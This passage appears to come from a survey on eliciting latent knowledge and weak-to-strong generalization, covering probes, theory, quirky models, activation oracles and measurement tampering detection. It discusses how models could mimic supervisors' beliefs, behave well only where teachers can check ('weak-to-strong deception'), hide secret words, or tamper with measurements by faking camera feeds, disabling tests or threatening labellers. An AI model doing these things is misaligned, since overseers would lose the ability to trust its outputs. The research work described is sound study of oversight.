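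Canavan and colleagues compared several methods that use no labels from the task itself, including asking the model directly, CCS, and the top principal component. They also tested a relative of ICM that takes less compute, in which the model labels some examples and then sees its own labels as it labels them again. Earlier work had found this about as accurate as ICM. Another method trained a probe with correct labels on an easy task, judging whether one number is larger than another, and applied it to the hard task. Other studies have examined this kind of transfer in more detail. As in the original CCS experiments, the researchers used the true labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", so a developer without labels could do worse.

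**Salient features other than truth.** Canavan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. They added a sentence reporting that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. Although this sentence carried no information about which solution was correct, it reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, and within 2 when they changed its tense. The researchers suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar. A human supervisor's opinion is the same kind of feature as the professor's answer.

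The next test used real statements by politicians, each labeled for both political leaning and factual correctness. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's answers followed it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except some ensembles of probes still matched political leaning better than factual correctness. In a similar test with news comments, most methods followed toxicity even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the facts needed to judge many of the political claims, which could explain part of the result. But the developer would still have received labels for the wrong concept despite the prompt.

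A developer who searches for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on, and CCS's third step could fail on such unbalanced data. If every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting the averages should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. On the mathematics problems, CCS and the top principal component did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were wrong, they did as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

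The other test used sequences of ten computer commands, and some sequences downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on the easy task, which never used those sequences, had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. With balanced data, CCS could reach 0.75 on the 8B model.

**Questions without an answer.** In this test, Llama 3.1 70B judged a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, such as a statement about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. To measure this, the researchers mixed the two sets of scores in equal proportions and calculated the share of the variation that came from variation among the solutions. If the solutions score +1 or −1 and all the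 opinions score 0, the share is 100%. If the opinions also score +1 or −1, equally often, it is 50%. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none that worked without task labels reached a share of 60%. These methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, so a developer could not use their scores to decide which answers to ignore.

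Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined up to 256 probes, either random ones or the leading principal components, in the hope that some would track the truth. They weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the others or by how well it did on the easy task. The second trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, so that the easy labels might exclude irrelevant features. Both sometimes did better than the existing methods, with the ensembles of principal components the exception on the political statements. Neither was reliable across the three challenges. Voting helps only if the misleading feature does not dominate most of the probes.

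They also tried a remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts the pairs of statements into clusters by their activations and subtracts a separate average for each cluster. This should remove a distracting feature in the same way as the last word. It did not appreciably improve results on the problems with the professor's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models or test the weak-to-strong confidence loss, and they read the answers without letting the model reason in writing first. Their mixture of mathematics and politics is also artificial, and some methods simply learned to tell the two sources apart. They also did not test a model that deliberately interferes with the search, and such a model could make the results worse.

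The researchers could measure each failure only because they had the true labels. Suppose a developer used one of these methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people do not notice. She would have no correct labels for those cases, and a probe that tracked what looks legal to people would match her judgment on every case she could check.

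## When does theory say a student will beat a weaker teacher?

Large students often beat their teachers in the OpenAI experiments, although training rewarded them for reproducing their teachers' labels. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the OpenAI paper, explains why this is puzzling. A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a probability and raises the probability of those that predict the data well. If one of a strong model's hypotheses is an exact copy of its teacher, then the copy fits the labels best, as the supervisor simulator does, and with enough labels the student should settle on it.

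A student may beat a weaker teacher if none of its hypotheses copies the teacher exactly. The post compares this to a reader who considers only grammatical sentences and so cannot learn the typos in a textbook. A student can have every hypothesis the teacher has and still be unable to copy it. For example, a teacher might give a 50% chance to "this coin always lands heads" and 50% to "it always lands tails". Labels drawn one at a time from this teacher look like flips of a fair coin, and the student may have no hypothesis for a fair coin. A commenter objected that such a teacher would really produce all heads or all tails, which the student could imitate.

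The post's author still expects the student to end up copying the teacher if it is strong enough and has enough labels. The author suggests capping the total influence of the teacher's labels, however many there are, but admits that the formal details are rushed. A theorem guaranteeing that the student beats the teacher therefore needs an assumption that stops the student from copying, and the theorems differ in which assumption they use.

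### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict numbers. Let *t*(*x*) be the true value for input *x*, *w*(*x*) the teacher's prediction and *s*(*x*) the student's. The distance *d*(*f*, *g*) between two functions is the average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over all inputs, so *d*(*w*, *t*) is the teacher's error. The student is the function in a class *F* that is closest to the teacher, and the remaining distance between them, *d*(*s*, *w*), is the misfit.

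The theorem needs two assumptions about *F*. It must contain the truth, and it must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in *F* is also in *F*. A model meets the convexity condition if the developer adjusts only its last linear layer. The result is

*d*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *d*(*w*, *t*) − *d*(*s*, *w*)

In words, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. The proof has three steps:

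1. Expanding the square gives *d*(*w*, *t*) = *d*(*s*, *t*) + *d*(*s*, *w*) + 2*c*, where *c* is the average of (*t* − *s*)(*s* − *w*). The inequality holds if *c* is not negative.
2. Move the student a small fraction *h* of the way towards the truth. Because *F* is convex and contains the truth, the new function is also in *F*. Its distance from the teacher is *d*(*s*, *w*) + 2*hc* + *h*²*d*(*s*, *t*).
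3. The student was already as close to the teacher as *F* allows, so 2*hc* + *h*²*d*(*s*, *t*) cannot be negative. Dividing by *h* and letting *h* shrink to zero shows that *c* is not negative either.

For example, if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit of (√0.30 − √0.12)², or about 0.04.

The result is attractive for weak supervision because a developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels. But she cannot tell from the misfit whether *F* contains the truth. For example, a student that could only give the same answer to every question would have a large misfit and might be worse than its teacher. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a class that nearly contains the truth and a student that sees a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms that shrink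 as the class gets closer to the truth and the number of labels grows. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit.

If *F* also contains an exact copy of the teacher, that copy is the closest function to the teacher, so the misfit is zero and the student's error stays at 0.30. A student that can get within 0.01 of its teacher still has an error of at least 0.20, by the triangle inequality.

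A supervisor simulator creates this situation. Both of the theorem's assumptions can still hold, because a linear layer on rich activations may be able to express the honest reporter, the simulator and every mixture of the two. But the theorem then guarantees only that the student does no worse than the supervisor.

### When correct labels outvote wrong ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example of a student that copies its teacher. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words can match every label by putting all its weight on these two words, and it then learns nothing new.

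Their theorem describes students that cannot do this without making other mistakes. Each case has neighbours, such as paraphrases of a review, and the student gives most cases the same answer as most of their neighbours. The data must also have a property called expansion. Suppose the teacher mislabels a fraction *α*, below one half, of the cases that share a true answer. Expansion with constant *c* means, roughly, that the neighbours of any large enough share of the correctly labelled cases include more than *c* times that share of the mislabelled ones. The theorem requires this only of sets of cases that the student's possible mistakes can pick out.

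If the student gives one answer throughout every neighbourhood, its error is at most

(its disagreement with the teacher's labels) + *α*(1 − 1.5*c*)

With *α* = 20%, *c* = 0.9 and a disagreement of 15%, the limit is 15% − 7% = 8%. If the student copied every label, the formula would give −7%, which is impossible. A student that gives neighbours the same label therefore cannot copy this teacher exactly, because repeating the teacher's mistake on one case means making the same mistake on neighbours that the teacher labelled correctly.

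Lang and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a pre-trained model uses to represent a text's meaning. On negative reviews that the rule had labelled, they measured an expansion of about 0.85. The rule was wrong on 11% of these reviews, and the student was wrong on 4% in the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, expansion was only about 0.50, and the student's worst error was 35%, slightly above the rule's 33%. Where the rule had abstained, the student was wrong on 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

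In the vault, whether expansion holds depends on which scenes are neighbours. If the predictor's activations group all thefts together, the supervisor's correct labels on thefts with an uncovered camera can outweigh her wrong labels on thefts behind a photograph. A student could not then call the covered thefts safe without also getting some of the others wrong, which rules out the simulator. But the activations may instead group scenes by what a guard would believe. Expansion then fails, because covered thefts sit next to scenes with a real diamond and the simulator answers consistently within every neighbourhood.

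Lang and colleagues prove that a developer can estimate expansion from a finite sample, although finding the worst set of cases exactly takes too much computation. She needs to know which of the teacher's labels are wrong to make the estimate, and a weak supervisor cannot tell her that for the covered-lens scenes.

### When the truth is among the most prominent features

A student that can copy its teacher may still fail to if it has too few labels. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove this for a simplified model of fine-tuning. Each input is a long list of random numbers, called features, and a small group of favoured features varies more than the rest. The sign of one favoured feature gives the true answer. The teacher has only a subset of the student's features, with less emphasis on the favoured ones, so the student can represent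 anything the teacher can.

The teacher learns from *n* correct labels and then labels a larger set of inputs for the student. Both are linear classifiers that fit every training label exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. On a new input, the student's score is equivalent to *λ* times the true signal plus random noise of the same typical size as the signal. The student's accuracy is therefore 1/2 + arctan(*λ*)/π, which is 50% when *λ* is 0, 75% when it is 1 and about 97% when it is 10.

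As *n* grows, either *λ* grows without limit and the student approaches perfect accuracy, or *λ* shrinks to zero and the student does no better than guessing. The student can approach perfect accuracy even when the teacher's own accuracy approaches 50%. Each weak label is slightly correlated with the true label, and this signal adds up along the favoured feature, while the errors are spread over a huge number of unimportant features.

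To succeed, the student needs enough weak labels and enough emphasis on the favoured features. Wu and Sahai simulated one setting where the student succeeds and one where it fails, each with 50 correct labels. Scaled up to 1,000 correct labels, their formulas give the student in the successful setting a million features, 63 of which have about 250 times the variance of the others. In the failing setting, the student has about 31,600 features, 251 of which have only twice the variance of the others.

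The successful student matches all its training labels, so its misfit on them is zero. This is consistent with the misfit inequality, which uses the average misfit over all inputs. The labels are too few to determine the teacher's rule across a million features, so the student disagrees with the teacher on new inputs.

Wu and Sahai expect this protection to disappear once weak labels far outnumber features, because a student that learns by gradient descent would then imitate its teacher. They expect imitation with fewer labels if the direction of the teacher's mistakes is moderately prominent among the student's features. They have not proved either claim. In a model that has learned to predict what people believe, the guard's opinion could well be such a direction. The theorem's division of features into a few prominent ones, including the truth, and many negligible ones would then no longer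 hold.

### When the labels only have to indicate a concept

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, start from a more pessimistic result about training on weak labels. They treat a strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and assume that the desired behaviour is one of them. The teacher has the right concept but executes it badly. In their example, a small model answers as a pirate, as instructed, but says that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*.

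Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the strong model towards the teacher's answers, while other forces hold it near its original behaviour. The fine-tuned model is therefore a compromise between the teacher, which gets facts wrong, and the original model, which does not talk like a pirate. If both have a squared error of 0.4 and the two pulls are equally strong, the fine-tuned model's expected error is at least 0.2. More labels do not lower this limit.

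In their alternative, called refinement, the developer puts several questions with the teacher's answers into a prompt, adds a new question, and has the strong model answer it. She then fine-tunes the strong model on answers produced this way. The examples show the model which concept she wants, and the model supplies the facts from its own knowledge. In the pirate example, the refined answer names Paul Newman and keeps the accent.

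Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with two methods from the OpenAI paper. GPT-4o-mini was the student and Llama 2 7B the teacher. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 10 for its content and its pirate style, on a shortened version of the TruthfulQA benchmark:

| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Training a chain of models, each on the last one's answers | 3.79 | 8.42 |
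| A substitute for the confidence loss, mixing the student's own answers into the training data | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The researchers needed a substitute because they could not change how OpenAI trains its models. On mathematics problems, training on refined answers improved GPT-3.5 Turbo, while training directly on weak answers often made it substantially worse. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined answers. Somerstep and colleagues argue that a weakly supervised model should have to beat both its teacher and the same model without weak supervision.

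Somerstep and colleagues prove that the refined answers approach the right concept as the number of examples in the prompt grows. In their setup, the strong model weights each concept by how prominent it was beforehand and how well it predicts the teacher's answers. The proof assumes that the teacher's flawed version of the right concept does not overlap with any other concept.

A supervisor simulator breaks that assumption. If the strong model has a concept of "what the supervisor would say", that concept predicts her answers better than the truth does. For example, if the truth starts with a weight of 90% and the simulator with 10%, and each hard question's label is three times as probable under the simulator, then the simulator has a weight of 96% after five such labels. By this calculation, refinement would make the problem worse, because the extra examples would help the model identify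 the wrong concept. If she labeled only easy questions, the weights would stay at 90% and 10%.

### What refinement cannot remove

Some of the same researchers later found that refinement has limits even without a simulator. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) allows the strong model to remain unsure which concept the examples illustrate. If it picks the right concept 90% of the time, one refined answer in ten expresses a different concept, and a student trained on these answers learns the same mixture. More training data does not reduce this error if the number of examples in each prompt is fixed. Direct training on weak labels also leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

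They then show that a better method exists in principle. The developer estimates the strong model's concepts from its own answers and the weak model's concepts from the weak answers, then matches each weak concept to its nearest strong one. She uses the weak model to determine how often to use each concept, and the strong model to determine what answers go with it. Under the paper's assumptions, the error shrinks to zero as both sets of answers grow.

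Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and doubt that it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tried a rough version on the pirate task. They sorted the strong model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned that model on the cluster closest to the weak model's answers. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy. Refinement also kept the accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona.

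The method requires that each concept be recoverable from the data and that every weak concept be closer to its true counterpart than to any other concept by a clear margin. A simulator violates the second requirement because the supervisor's version of "the diamond is safe" is closer to "the supervisor would think the diamond is safe" than to the truth. The matching step would then select the simulator.

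### Learning a feature the model almost has

Most of these theorems keep the student's features fixed, but full fine-tuning changes them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a small network whose features change as it trains on a reward, a score for the quality of each answer. The strong model starts with information that narrows the direction it needs for the task to a small region of its input space, but does not identify the direction itself. It generates inputs almost entirely within that region, the weak model scores them, and the strong model adjusts its weights after each score.

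Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the strong model's neurons for the task learn the right direction. The number of inputs needed grows as *s*³ᐟ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where *s* is the number of dimensions in the region. For *s* = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 inputs, whether the whole input space has ten thousand dimensions or a million. The model also keeps the features it uses for other tasks if those tasks have enough neurons of their own. In the same setting, standard fine-tuning destroys features that resemble the target.

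This supports the idea that weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model already has in rough form. It does not guarantee a student more accurate than its teacher, because the weak model's own error limits the guaranteed precision. The theorem also assumes that the weak model's neurons already point almost exactly in the true direction, so it does not cover a supervisor who judges by the footage. If her direction also lay within the region, nothing in the procedure would steer the student away from it.

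*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026) gives an exact condition for networks whose features are random and fixed. It divides the true function into components of increasing complexity. In two of the cases it covers, the student beats its teacher if and only if the part of the true function beyond a certain complexity is negligible compared with the teacher's error. Random features contain nothing learned about what supervisors believe, so this setting leaves out the simulator.

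### Where the student's mistakes fall

The misfit inequality limits only an average error, so a student can beat its teacher overall while its remaining mistakes are concentrated in cases the teacher cannot judge. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one form of this, called weak-to-strong deception, in which the student behaves well where the teacher knows the answer and badly where only the student knows it.

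In these experiments, language models learned to choose the less harmful of two replies. The teachers were GPT-2 and similar small models, and the students were larger models of up to 7 billion parameters, with some further tests on larger ones. Each student learned from the teacher's choices, either alone or with a second, conflicting goal. One version of the second goal directly rewarded harmful choices the student was already making, and the other trained it on examples of helpful replies.

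Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. They then looked at the cases that the student got right without the conflicting goal and wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these cases that the student's model knows and the teacher does not. If the conflicting goal causes 100 new mistakes, and 30 of them are on cases that only the student's model knows, the score is 0.3.

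In the first set of experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose with the gap in ability between teacher and student. Part of this rise is automatic, because a stronger student can handle more cases that its teacher cannot. But with the largest GPT-2 as teacher, the score grew faster than the share of such cases. Most students still beat their teachers on average.

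The word "deception" suggests intent, which the experiments do not establish. A simpler process could produce much the same pattern. Where the teacher is unsure, its labels give the student little guidance, so a conflicting goal can influence the student more there. Yang and colleagues found a similar trend in mistakes made without a conflicting goal, but they could not tell whether it came from the student's behaviour or the teacher's wrong labels.

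They tried two remedies. Training only on correct, confident labels did not reduce the scores. This fits the simpler explanation, because such labels provide no direct information about cases outside the teacher's knowledge. Placing a model of intermediate ability between teacher and student reduced the scores, but much of the problem remained.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, connect such mistakes to the misfit theory. They use the misfit to derive an upper limit on the student's error, and they test the limit's components in four training setups on two datasets about safe and helpful replies. They measure how often the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak model is uncertain. The best predictor of these failures was the variance of the strong model's confidence scores across examples. How closely the two models' scores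 moved together was a weaker predictor.

Some of the patterns reversed between the datasets, and Osooli and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in where the weak model is uncertain. They have not shown that choosing or training models for lower variance reduces the failures.

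## How far are trained networks from the worst case?

ARC's counterexamples matter less if trained networks store plain facts in a simple, human-like form. Experiments on real networks provide evidence on whether they do, and on whether a method can then pick out the truth rather than what a supervisor would believe.

### Do different systems learn the same concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives one reason to expect trained networks to have human-like concepts. Most details of any part of the world make no difference to things far away from it. For example, someone across the room from a balloon doesn't need to know the position of each gas molecule inside it, because a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, capture nearly everything about the gas that could affect her. The hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarized briefly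 in this way, that human concepts are roughly these summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at the same ones.

If the hypothesis holds, a predictor for the vault will have variables close to what people mean by "diamond" and "in the vault". The honest translation is then short, and a penalty on long reporters no longer works against it. But the hypothesis doesn't make the simulator any longer. A guard's beliefs also have effects far from her, since they determine whether she raises the alarm, so "what the guard believes" may be a natural summary too. Both translations would then be short, and training could still produce either one.

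Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations of data converge, even between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. Their reasons are that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

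Huh and colleagues compare vision models with language models using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they find its nearest neighbours among the other images according to the vision model's activations. They do the same for its caption with the language model, and the score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share. If each list has ten neighbours and three are in common, the image scores 0.3. Better language models scored higher, but the average reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

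Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that several popular similarity scores rise with network size even when two sets of activations are unrelated. Longer lists of activations match better by chance, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, deeper networks have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, the three researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the score many times, and counted only the excess over the shuffled scores.

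They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Scores that compare the whole arrangement of the data no longer rose systematically with model size, and for one of them the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours among 1,024 images, two unrelated sets of activations would share about 1% of their neighbours, so a score of 0.16 is well above chance. Larger networks seem to agree more on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are.

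Critics also question what the agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers have not settled what the networks are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures do not by themselves show that two networks represent the same reality, and that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation.

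Strong convergence would let a developer label concepts in a small model she understands and carry the labels over to a larger one by matching scenes. If the models shared only neighbourhoods, she might learn that they group the vault's scenes the same way, but not whether they group them by where the diamond is or by what a guard would believe. Two models that learned from the same human writing could share both groupings.

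Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for convergence also assumes that every observation corresponds to exactly one event, so that no sensor loses information. This assumption does not hold for the vault's camera.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Even if a network represents the truth simply, a probe trained on trusted cases may pick up something else that matches the truth on those cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to test this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with correct labels and a second set of labels containing a systematic mistake. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

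A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and incorrectly when "Bob" appears. With "Bob" in the prompt, it accepts sums whose first digit is one too high on addition problems, and it chooses the region's most populous city on questions about capitals.

In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. Because the right answer and the model's output are the same whenever Alice's name appears, a probe could fit the training labels by learning to predict either one. A probe that learned to predict the output would repeat the model's mistakes once Bob's name appeared, much as the supervisor simulator repeats the guard's.

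Probes trained on Bob's labels set a lower reference point, with an AUROC of only 0.53 for the truth on his hard questions. Probes trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts set the upper one, at 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap. The table gives the share for several methods:

| Method | Questions used for training | Share of the gap recovered |
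|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question | Alice's easy questions, labelled | 75% |
| Difference between the average activations for true and false answers | Alice's easy questions, labelled | 72% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top principal component | All questions | 36% |

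The methods that need no labels did worse when they used all the data, even though their main attraction is that they can use unlabelled data. Their one advantage was that their accuracy on the easy questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones fairly well, whereas a labelled probe could do well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones.

Much of the variation in the results came from the choice of layer. Early layers held little information about the answer. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when Bob's name appeared, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that is nearly as informative as the best one. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90 on the easy questions, their rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88, which is 95% of the way from chance (0.50) to 0.90. A developer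 can apply this rule without labels for hard questions. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because middle layers had generalised better in their own results, which they could see only because they had those labels.

The results are encouraging, and recovery rose with the ability of the original model, but it also depended on the wording of the prompts. For one model, Mistral 7B, replacing a single template with ten or more varied ones cut average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%. Recovery for CCS trained on the easy questions fell from 67% to about zero, while recovery for the best labelled probe barely changed. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness reversed most of the drop in the average.

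Quirky models are also easier to probe for the truth than a model trained by a weak supervisor would be. Fine-tuning rewarded each quirky model for correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so training favored computing the truth. The mistaken rule for addition also depends on the correct sum. A model that learned only from a mistaken supervisor would lack that reward. In the quirky models, the feature competing with the truth was the model's own output, which forms late in the network, whereas a language model might represent what people believe in the same middle layers as the truth.

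### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer could also train the model itself on questions she can label and hope that it answers harder ones honestly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), with questions ranging from primary-school science to university mathematics and physics. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after learning from easy examples, after learning from hard ones, and with no examples. For example, if accuracy is 50% with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, easy examples give 80% of the benefit of hard ones.

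For Llama 2 70B, the share was usually between 70% and 100%, often with only eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In a test on university questions, it stayed near 100% for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The share fell when the gap in difficulty was very large. In one comparison on university questions, US eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples gave 57%.

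Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones. When people mislabelled 10% of easy university-level science questions and 20% of hard ones, a probe trained on the easy questions did better on the hard ones. This supports the earlier suggestion that a cautious supervisor should discard labels she does not trust.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, possibly by pointing it to a general representation of truth. But experts know the answers to all the study's questions, so a model that learned what a knowledgeable person would say would score as well as one that learned what is true. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

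Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, had already looked for cases where such rival rules give different answers. They trained reward models to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. For each of 69 pairs of example types, they trained on one type and tested on the other. Changing the subject often lowered accuracy only a little. After training on answers about Python programming, for example, LLaMA-30B judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy.

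Other pairs tested for specific failures. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that the responder would receive $100 for using them. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward model often preferred the disobedient response in such tests. It also favoured responses that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise a persona familiar from internet text rather than to judge whether a response follows instructions.

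In Clymer and colleagues' experiments, the reward model chose the response that was less surprising under the original language model on 70% of test examples, and the correct response on only 66%. They doubt that it was measuring surprise directly, and suggest, on weak evidence, that features common in the pretraining text are more salient to the model. Larger models generalised better when only the subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did not when the test targeted a specific misreading of the instructions.

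The researchers collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and tried seven methods, including CCS and several that read the model's activations. The best method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* treats this as weak evidence that no method generalises reliably without a more specific structural assumption. The evidence does seem weak, since the study tried a handful of methods on models that are now old. But in their 2026 tests on newer models, Canavan and colleagues also found no method that was reliable across their challenges.

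Success on this benchmark would also prove less than failure does. A method that fails cannot even separate following instructions from resembling internet text. But Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, so a method that passes might have found the supervisor simulator.

### Training a model to read another's activations

A probe answers one question, and it needs new training for each new question. Recent work trains a language model to answer any question about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to read. They run the original on some text, record its activations, and add them, rescaled, to the copy's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt. The rest of the prompt asks a question in ordinary language, such as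 "Is this statement true?" They fine-tune the copy on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the hidden instructions that the original model received
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations

An activation oracle is a reporter in ARC's sense. A supervisor simulator could answer many of the oracle's training questions equally well, because the researchers knew the answers. The word-prediction task needs no human judgement, but a person usually wrote the words being predicted.

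Oracles have nevertheless recovered some information that was absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model, although they had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. In another test, the researchers taught models invented facts about fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The open models themselves answered open-ended questions correctly more than 80% of the time, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models could state.

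Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines how well an oracle's confidence matches its accuracy. Its work on a newer 27-billion-parameter model also shows how easily an oracle can go wrong for mundane reasons. The original training code had to be adapted to that model's design, and when reading several layers, it collected activations from a window shifted by one position.

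Researchers are already asking these oracles harder questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes that it is under evaluation or in real use. It presents the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the option it read last. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives its oracle activations from every layer, whereas earlier oracles usually read one layer at a time. Both designs still need questions with known answers.

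The secret-word models come closer to concealment than the quirky models do, but their training penalised them only for saying the word, not for representing it in their activations. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may also leave an unusually clear trace, so Karvonen and colleagues used models trained on a mix of 90% ordinary chat and 10% word game. They caution that realistic training changes a model in many more ways at once.

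A reader can also fail when the information is still in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that already had a secret word, expecting each oracle to specialize in its model's secret. For models trained only on the word game and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

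The loss was mostly limited to the word present throughout the oracle's own training, possibly because training teaches the oracle to ignore a feature that appears in every example and never helps answer the training questions. Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the information was there but did not show up in its answers. Bersia and Gaintseva could train those probes because they had chosen the words themselves, so a developer auditing a system for an unknown secret could not run the same check.

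## What is special about tampering with measurements?

The methods described so far try to find what a model takes to be true, but none does so reliably when a person's opinion is just as easy to pick up. Redwood Research's work on measurement tampering addresses the narrower problem of detecting whether somebody interfered with the measurements in a given case. The researchers expect interference to leave traces that ordinary mistakes do not.

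### When the only mistakes are deliberate

In this setting, the weak supervisor has measurements that show what happened unless someone interferes with them. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* gives examples of interference, such as a system replacing a camera feed with fake footage, disabling the tests on a program or threatening the people who label its work. In Redwood's datasets, untampered measurements give the answer directly, so turning them into labels takes no learning or judgement.

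Suppose the vault's supervisor gives 300 wrong labels, 100 because a photograph covers the lens and 200 because she misreads footage of an unfamiliar lock. A perfect tampering detector would catch the first 100 but not the other 200. Redwood's setting assumes that the supervisor makes no mistakes of the second kind, so a strong model has none to copy.

The measurements also have to be robust enough that they are unlikely to all be wrong by chance. For example, if three independent sensors each wrongly report a diamond one time in 100, all three do so one time in a million, so a unanimous false report is very unlikely to be an accident.

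Every measurement looks good in both real and fake positives, so the developer cannot use the measurements alone to tell them apart. The developer needs another difference between them, and *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* proposes two candidates.

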